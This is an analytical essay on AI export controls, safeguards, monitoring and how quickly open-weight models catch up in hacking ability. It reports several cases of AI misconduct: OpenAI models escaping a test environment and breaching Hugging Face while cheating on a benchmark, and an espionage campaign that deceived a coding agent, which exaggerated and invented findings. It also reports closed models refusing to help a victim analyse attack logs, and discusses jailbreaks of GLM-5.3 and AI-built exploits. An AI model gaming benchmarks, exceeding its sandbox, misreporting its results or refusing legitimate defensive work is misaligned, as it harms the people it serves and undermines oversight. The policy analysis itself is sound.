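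Even an accurate filter will mostly stop people who meant no harm, because attackers are a small minority of users. Suppose, using invented rates, that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a filter stops 99 per cent of attackers' requests and wrongly stops 2 per cent of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, the filter would stop 99 of the 100 that come from attackers, along with about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 200 for each attack it stops. Sending the stopped requests to a weaker model is a sensible way to make this less annoying.

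Fable 5's safeguards have done well in tests for a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. SecurityWeek reports that outsiders whom Anthropic invited to attack the filters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had also spent thousands of hours in total on the safeguards and found none. But Amazon's researchers found a narrow bypass within days of the launch. The 99 per cent success rate of the new filter applies only to their technique, and is weak evidence of how well the filter would block the next one.

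Other models have done worse, with professional testers getting past their safety defences more than 70 per cent of the time in research cited by Just Security. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find universal bypasses, and doubts that any developer can prevent them all. Developers can realistically aim to make bypasses hard to find, limit what each one unlocks, and detect their use quickly.

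After the June dispute, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a scale for rating how severe a bypass is. An assessor scores how much new ability the bypass gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. If the bypass gives attackers only what they could already get elsewhere, the assessor stops at 0.

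A bypass's severity score depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a user had tricked a model into finding it then, before any other tool could, the bypass would have been severe. The same trick would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. Scoring a bypass against the tools available at the time is a better way to set a limit than the 40-bit rule for encryption, which officials left in place while computers got faster. It also means a filter becomes less valuable as unrestricted models catch up.

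Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably score 0. A developer that grades its own failures has a strong incentive to conclude that competitors' models can do the same thing, so outsiders should do the grading. Anthropic also does not seem to think its current safeguards are enough for future models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

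### Answers that may need an export licence

Filters that block hacking requests do not cover everything that export law restricts. The Law Reform Institute, an American research group, tested whether public models would give out technical data on weapons. It worked with an expert who used to help the State Department decide which items belonged on the Munitions List. They tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of military equipment, and every model produced information that would probably need an export licence in at least one category.

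The testers asked plainly and didn't try to bypass safeguards, so a more determined user could probably have got more. But nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were correct, and the test was too small to show how often models give out such information. The institute has not published the categories, to avoid guiding people looking for this information.

Just Security argues that the developer of a hosted model is legally the exporter of its answers, because the developer decides who can use the model and what safeguards it has. In civil cases, an exporter can be liable even without intending to break the rules, so a developer might break the law even when a user tricks its model.

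The usual exemption for published information does not always cover a model's answers. If a model combines facts from twenty public papers into a working design that nobody has published, the design may not be exempt, even though each fact is. An expert can need hours to decide whether one document falls under the rules, and a popular model answers a vast number of questions a day. Developers could refuse every question that touches on aerospace, advanced manufacturing or other controlled fields, but this would make their models useless to many engineers and students. The essay recommends concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and taking account of what foreign models can already do, which is probably the only version of this rule that developers could follow.

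### Monitoring and account bans

A filter checks each request separately, but an attack may consist of hundreds of requests that each look harmless. Developers therefore also search their records for suspicious patterns and close the accounts responsible. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses. It admitted that this policy had "real costs" with customers. A law firm, for example, might not want another company to store its clients' secrets for a month.

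The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best public example of what monitoring can do. The company detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a group working for the Chinese state. The group had built a system around Anthropic's coding agent to target a series of organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, human operators stepped in at only a few points.

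Through monitoring, Anthropic could see one customer attacking roughly thirty organisations, each of which could at most notice the attack on itself. The company could also watch how the attackers worked. Their tools were mostly ordinary and freely available, but the extent to which they handed work over to the model was new. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results.

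But monitoring came too late to stop the group from deceiving the model or to prevent the few successful break-ins. Closing an account does not recover stolen data, and its users can open another or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Developers may also have missed similar campaigns, so we cannot infer from one detected case how often monitoring works.

Attackers who use AI may be easier to catch for now. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, found in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Defenders could lose this advantage as the models improve.

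### What the law requires

American law still leaves most of these controls to the developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers work with the government before they release advanced models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the order's instruction to create, within 60 days, a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and deciding which ones count as a "covered frontier model". Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after the order, almost certainly before this process was finished and therefore without the standard that the president had requested.

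The voluntary system can still influence who gets a model. On 26 June another American developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners and had told the government who they were. No law required the company to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It called the limited release a short-term step.

In September the White House and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord supports steps similar to Anthropic's practice of letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Such evaluators could check whether a developer's filters and monitoring work as it claims. At present, outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's claims.

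The European Union and California have binding laws for AI developers, but neither specifies which customers a developer should accept or which questions it should refuse. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

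Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. In June, days before the Commerce letter arrived, he argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change that needs no new law. Once BIS has decided which technical abilities concern it, it could publish them in a temporary category of the control list, so every developer would know the threshold in advance. Until officials do something like this, they can still send other companies the kind of letter they sent Anthropic.

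## Does commercial pressure undo the controls?

The Commerce Department kept its order on Anthropic's models in force for eighteen days. The encryption controls lasted for decades, but the government gave up most of them after software companies had complained for years about lost sales. One might reasonably expect similar pressure to lead the government to give up controls on AI.

When a government forbids a sale, the seller immediately knows roughly how much revenue it has lost and can show lawmakers the figure. The benefit, such as an attack that doesn't happen or a weapon that a rival army gets later, is uncertain and spread over a whole population, and nobody can identify the people who were spared. The seller therefore has a good reason to hire lobbyists, while each person who benefits has hardly any. If a foreign company then sells the customer something similar, the seller can also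 argue that the country lost the business and gained no security.

Chips complicate this account because they are scarce. Software companies can make another copy of a program for almost nothing, so no American had to go without when a German bank bought strong encryption in the 1990s. But a chip sold to a buyer in Shanghai cannot also be sold to one in Texas, so some American companies gain when their government blocks a foreign sale.

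### Chip sales to China

In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia had designed for China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the requirement as leverage in the US-China tariff dispute. The administration reversed course in July, telling Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Sales were very low because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. They came to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*.

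President Trump met President Xi in South Korea that October. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip, and that the United States would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The rule followed on 13 January 2026. It requires exporters to show that the sale will not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

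The next day Trump put a 25 per cent duty on imports of such chips, according to Mayer Brown (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the testing condition meant Nvidia had to send them to the United States and pay the duty before shipping them to China. The American Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxed the import.

By late August, Nvidia had shipped its first H200 chips to China but still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. In November Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months to sell the H200, resigned as chief executive. The following week, on 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips. She gave no reason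 and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). By early December Huang was back as chief executive and defending licensed sales again.

The Chinese sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion in the same quarter. The government's share would have been about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price. That is little money for a government, but the arrangement builds an odd incentive into a security rule, since the government now collects more when it approves more sales.

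Huang's argument is about the long run. He told a podcaster in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also warns that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the January rule in similar terms, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Software companies argued similarly in the 1990s that a customer who built its work around a foreign program would be hard to win back.

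Opponents answer that the chips would help Chinese laboratories catch up and could help the Chinese army. According to the transcript Hendrix published of the Senate hearing on 3 December, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk" and asked why the government had allowed it. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to advanced chip sales "slammed shut".

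For now the opponents have the stronger argument, because Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Huang's worry about habits is more serious. According to Sharma, when DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day. But moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so the habit is not yet hard to break.

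It is also unclear how much Nvidia contributed to the loosening. The H200 decision followed a summit as well as a lobbying campaign. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* relays a Reuters report that in 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other companies to the Entity List. The administration held off because it was wary of escalating tensions. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which gives it a way to retaliate that no foreign government had during the argument over encryption.

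China's government has also limited these sales. After Washington approved sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it so that they would use Chinese chips, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). For several months, Chinese industrial policy may have kept out more H200s than American licensing did.

### The open-weights letter

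In July 2026 the industry stopped a restriction before it was imposed. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, senior officials debated restricting Chinese open models, including by banning American cloud companies from doing business with the models' makers, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

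On 24 July a group of companies published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Microsoft guided the effort, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, and Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed within days, but Anthropic did not sign. By 3 August the list had passed 270 names, including Amazon, SpaceX, Spotify and Uber.

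Nvidia and the other signatories argue that open models lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let defenders study and run advanced AI on their own machines. They describe distillation as a normal technique and want the government to address unlawful copying with targeted rules.

An incident that same month gave some support to the point about defenders. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but the models refused on security grounds, so it used open ones instead. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports the incident and notes that the models that did the damage were closed. A vetting scheme that recognised Hugging Face as the victim could have solved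 this problem, but only if it had been in place before the attack.

How a company makes its money predicts its position fairly well. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and cloud companies can rent out the machines to run them. Replit builds programming tools on other companies' models and wants cheap ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Replit's head of AI as saying that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because cheap open models compete with its products. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared officials would start deciding which models a company may offer, as they had just done to Anthropic.

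The administration then backed away and, according to the Times, turned to making American models more competitive. The voluntary testing framework it completed at the start of August expressly leaves released open models unrestricted, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports. By mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

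MacCarthy partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. But the letter probably wasn't the only cause. Xi was due to visit in September, and industry officials told the Times they expected no hard measures before then. Some people close to the White House had championed open models all along. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

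### Trust after the June order

Anthropic's newest models were off the market for less than three weeks, but the episode showed every foreign customer of an American developer that Washington could cut off a service overnight. France's president warned European governments against building on such models. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* calls the new doubts about American suppliers justified. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described American policy as volatile.

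Competitors saw an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai marketed its new open model by promising borderless access, and that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

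Graylin and Rosenwasser think none of this was coincidence. That is believable for the advertising, but Z.ai released its model the day after the order and Rio followed a day later, and nobody trains and tests a good model that quickly. The order may have affected when these products came out and how their makers described them, but it cannot be why they were built. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already based national models on Qwen.

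We also can't tell from these announcements how many customers left. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, but much of that year came before the order. According to Sharma, Moonshot's revenue from its paid service has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. But those customers pay for a hosted model, which a government could also cut off, so price and quality probably mattered to them more than independence. A count of cancelled contracts among foreign banks and governments, which plan years ahead and have the most to fear from a sudden shutdown, would be much better evidence.

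Governments that want independence from the United States may still hesitate to offend it. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

### Controls that have held

The limits on the most advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted. Just Security's essay mostly criticizes American export controls, but it accepts that the controls on this equipment "continue to impose meaningful costs and delays".

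The United States has also kept its ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported in November 2025 that Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to China were essentially nil. Nvidia still had a record quarter, and a year later its total revenue had doubled. Cloud companies were buying every advanced chip they could get, so Nvidia could sell elsewhere most of the chips it could not sell to China. A software company in 1996 could not make up for a lost foreign sale this way, because losing the sale did not free up a copy for another buyer.

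### Companies that ask for controls

Some companies lobby for restrictions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests for models, and he wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them.

Companies also restrict their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, limited their strongest cybersecurity models to vetted partners. By mid-July officials had begun to dictate who got access to the newest models, according to a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

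Critics see self-interest in the lobbying. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warned that a ban on Chinese models could lock in the two companies' dominance, because American businesses were turning to Chinese models as a cheaper substitute.

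Safety rules can protect large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose an approved test costs $5 million per model. A company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank may give up on releasing its model.

Amodei replied that a ban on open models would be protectionist and ineffective. His reply is compatible with the Times report, since a company can seek limits on distillation or chips without seeking a ban. But he also rejected the letter's reasoning about security, writing that it is "at least as likely" that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders.

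One way to test the charge is to ask what each proposal would cost the company making it. Keeping chips from China costs Anthropic very little and hampers its competitors, so its support for that policy isn't evidence of its motives. Mandatory testing would bind Anthropic too, though it might burden smaller developers more. The best evidence that Anthropic's concern is genuine is that it held back its own models in April and again in November, giving up sales that a competitor could take. A company's motives don't determine whether its policies are good. Nvidia's case for open models and for selling chips to China serves its commercial interests just as much, and both companies' arguments have to be judged on the evidence.

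### When pressure loosens a control

| Control | Equivalents abroad | Sellers who lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption, 1990s | A growing number | Much of the software industry | Mostly lifted by 2000 |
| H200 chips | Weaker and scarce | Mainly Nvidia and AMD | Loosened in January 2026, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Blackwell chips | Nothing close | Mainly Nvidia | Still banned |
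| Most advanced chipmaking machines | None expected before 2030 | Very few | Still banned |
| Chinese open-weight models | The models are already foreign | Hosts, chip sellers and many users | Proposed but not imposed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Disputed | Anthropic | Withdrawn after eighteen days |

Foreign availability is the explanation that best fits these results. The two bans that have held cover things China can neither make nor buy elsewhere. The government gave way or never acted where customers could already get an equivalent or where the product was already foreign. The H200 is the exception, because the government loosened that control while Huawei was still far behind. Nvidia's lobbying and the summit with Xi explain that decision better than competition does.

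The number of sellers is a less reliable guide. A large group can reach many members of Congress, and more than 270 organisations helped stop the proposed restrictions on Chinese models within weeks. But one very rich company can organise more easily than a large group, and Huang could take Nvidia's case directly to the president. Anthropic was alone in June and got its models back after it strengthened its filters and promised officials earlier access, so that control may have ended for reasons other than commercial pressure.

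The seller's need for the forbidden customer seems to matter more. The chip controls have cost Nvidia fairly little because it could sell its chips elsewhere. If the shortage ended and Nvidia had unsold chips, it would have much more reason to fight for the Chinese market. If Huawei could also supply that market, the chip controls would face the same two pressures that the encryption controls faced in the late 1990s.

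## How long does a restriction hold, and what can the delay buy?

Even a control that survives commercial pressure stops mattering once people can get an equivalent elsewhere. American officials accepted this about encryption in the 1990s and aimed mainly for delay. For AI, testers can measure the delay fairly directly by testing a new open-weight model and finding when a closed model first did as well.

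### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. A data analyst who knew little about security could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest would usually need someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months.

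The seven-month figure comes from a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which a model has to attack in 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall when it lacks hacking skill or when it loses track of a long plan. Nobody was defending the network, so a real one would be harder to attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

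An attacker who waits also pays less. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model comparable to Opus 4.5, was released five months after it. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices, while V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, of the next strong open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model finished the same network attack once in ten tries, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it got its own code running on none, compared with about 20 for the American models. The browser test also gives partial credit for steps such as crashing the program, and on that measure Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24.

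The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at building attacks. That is plausible because American developers' filters block many requests for working attacks, so a company training on their models' answers would collect few examples.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model finished AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot had even tried to make the model worse at hacking by cutting hacking data before it published the weights.

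### Turning test scores into months

Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more, partly because testers choose different tasks. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73 per cent of the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then compares the open model's ability with that of earlier American models.

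CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same approach. Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's separate estimate for hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest general estimate. It measures the time from the first day the public could use a closed model with a given score to the day a developer published the weights of a model with the same score.

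| Source | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The best since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
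| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at publication, 93 days by 3 December |

Developers' own figures tend to show a shorter lag. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance. Some of CAISI's tests were also private, so no developer could have trained a model on their questions. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American model on public mathematics problems (97 per cent against 100 on one set) but scored 44 per cent against 78 on CAISI's private programming test. A model that is two months behind on well-known tests may therefore be much further behind on unfamiliar work.

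The lag also grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, which is why Raschka has two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. If China stopped its companies from publishing weights, people who rely on open models would fall back about three months by this measure. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a company that gives vetted defenders early access can offer them more time than the public figures show. A Chinese laboratory, and perhaps its government, may likewise have better models than the ones it publishes.

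AI models' hacking ability can improve substantially in a few months. AISI estimates that before Mythos Preview, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every four to five months. At that rate, a model six months behind the best can complete tasks less than half as long. But if the lag stays the same, open models, which anyone can download, improve as fast as the best models do. AISI's December comparison found that the lag was broadly unchanged and that open models had become considerably more dangerous.

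### Why the gap closes

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains that training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper because chips deliver more computing per dollar each year and better training methods need less computing for the same result. More people can then afford to reach that level, which the paper calls the access effect. The richest developers can use the same savings to train better models and stay ahead, which it calls the performance effect.

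A simple formula gives the wait. Suppose a model costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor g each year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. Someone with a budget of B can afford the model when that equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years.

Suppose a model costs $500 million and that cost falls to a third each year. A group with $5 million can afford it once the cost has fallen by a factor of 100, which takes ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

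A control that multiplies the group's costs by m adds ln(m)/ln(g) years. With g = 3, doubling the cost adds about 7.6 months, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.1 years. The added time does not depend on the budget, so the same multiplier delays a poor group and a rich one equally. The faster training gets cheaper, the less time each control adds.

The assumed g of 3 is close to a recent estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski cite one in which better methods alone halve the computing needed about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. The group would then wait 4.4 years, and doubling its costs would add eight months. Cheaper chips would raise g somewhat and shorten the wait.

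The formula is more useful for comparing controls than for predicting dates, because skilled followers can catch up much sooner than it predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on Epoch AI's index. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh as many. With g at 3, the formula predicts that an elevenfold saving would take about 2.2 years. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but only a very large error would explain the difference. Moonshot may have saved computation by using published methods, avoiding other developers' mistakes or distilling their models. OpenAI may also have used more computation than GPT-5 needed.

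### When somebody publishes an equivalent

A group with $5 million can wait until the price of training a model falls to that amount or until another developer publishes an equivalent model, whichever comes first. In the example, the price takes 4.2 years to fall far enough. For hacking capabilities, publication has recently taken four to seven months. At that pace, a control that doubles the group's training costs would not delay it, because the group would use the published model instead of training its own.

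The control can still matter if it delays the publisher. If chip controls doubled Moonshot's costs and it could not raise its spending, the formula implies that its next model would come 7.6 months later, and everyone who downloads Moonshot's models would have to wait as well. But Chinese models are only about half a year behind at hacking, so the controls can be causing a longer delay than that only if Chinese developers would otherwise have been ahead.

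### Using the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, argues for using this period to prepare. She argues that to stop a dangerous ability from ever spreading, a government would have to control more and more people as training got cheaper, and would become steadily more intrusive. She says it should instead expect the ability to spread. When testers first find the ability in a leading model, they warn everyone else, and society has an "adaptation buffer", or time to strengthen its defences before the ability is widely available.

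On this view, a restriction can succeed even if it eventually fails to keep the technology contained, provided someone builds the defence before the delay ends. A delay of several years would allow time for new laws, new equipment and staff training. In four to seven months, a government can mostly speed up work that others have already begun.

Some of that work needs no advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. An organisation that fixes these problems is better protected against attackers, whichever model they use.

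### The flaws that Glasswing found

Project Glasswing is the best test of Toner's idea so far. In April 2026, it gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software by itself, while criminals still had nothing similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic.

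In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but earlier in September CAISI had separately ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking ability. The defenders' head start had lasted about four months.

Software maintainers fixed flaws much more slowly than Anthropic's models found them. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is about 31 fixes a month since April. At that pace, maintainers would need about 13 years to deal with the rest.

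The situation is probably better than that. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, they may have fixed the most dangerous ones first, and many of the reports may be recent. Even so, a model about as capable as Mythos Preview could presumably find many of the same unfixed flaws, and attackers can now download one. Most of the benefit of finding a flaw comes only when somebody repairs it, so another six months of restriction would have helped much more if the maintainers, some of whom are volunteers, had also had money and staff to write and test the repairs.

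A security fix can help attackers until users receive it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before it sends users the updated browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 these fixes and having it work out what each one repaired. For about $1,000 of computing, the model could build an attack that read a user's files and stole saved passwords as soon as the user opened a web page. The attack worked against six recent versions of Firefox.

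Even users with the newest available version would have been exposed, so installing updates promptly is not always enough. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, or withhold the fix's code until the update is ready. Either change is probably quicker to make than thousands of repairs, and would keep working against later models.

### Weaknesses that two companies kept secret

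In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) gives no algorithms or methods. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

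Delay is more useful here than for the Glasswing flaws because a replacement already exists. Organisations have to switch to the new standards rather than repair thousands of separate mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch in the first half of 2027.

Most of the internet will probably take longer, since export-grade keys remained on web servers for fifteen years. Secrecy is unlikely to last that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and every other laboratory now knows from the announcement that it is worth looking. An open-weight model might be able to repeat the work within months after a closed model of the same ability goes on sale. A foreign intelligence service might already have done so and would have good reason not to disclose it.

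Keeping the details secret also makes it harder to prepare, because a bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak cannot replace the most vulnerable ones first. Publishing the names would help the bank but also show attackers where to look. Withholding the methods seems the better choice as long as a safe replacement is available, the methods are hard to rediscover, and the companies give the people who maintain important systems enough detail to set priorities.

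The switch cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded. If the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages, a spy who recorded some in 2026 could decipher them after learning the method, even if the sender had changed systems by then. A sender whose secrets have to last decades therefore needed to switch before anyone recorded the messages.

### When delay is worth little

A delay of a few months does not help much if nobody can improve the defence in that time. Some waterworks and factories run on old control equipment that its makers no longer update. If the operator cannot replace it, an attacker who gets a capable model in November instead of June will find the same weaknesses. The delay spares the operator five months of danger, which is worth something, but the operator is no safer once it ends.

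The same problem could be much more serious with an engineered virus. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, longer than any lag in the table. Developers could not have begun until they knew which virus they were fighting. AISI warns that its estimate covers only hacking, so the lead time for help with biological weapons may be quite different. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence of weaker safeguards, not of dangerous knowledge.

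A restriction can also waste the delay it creates if it keeps the tool from defenders. If a government stopped everyone from using a model that finds software flaws, the flaws would still be there when an equivalent model appeared, and defenders and attackers would start looking for them at the same time. Vetted access, as in Project Glasswing, avoids this by letting defenders start first.

A government can quickly use up a head start. The June order kept every defender from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, about a tenth of the 148 days before people could download a model that matched it in AISI's tests. Woodward and Rogoyski note that government users in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts.

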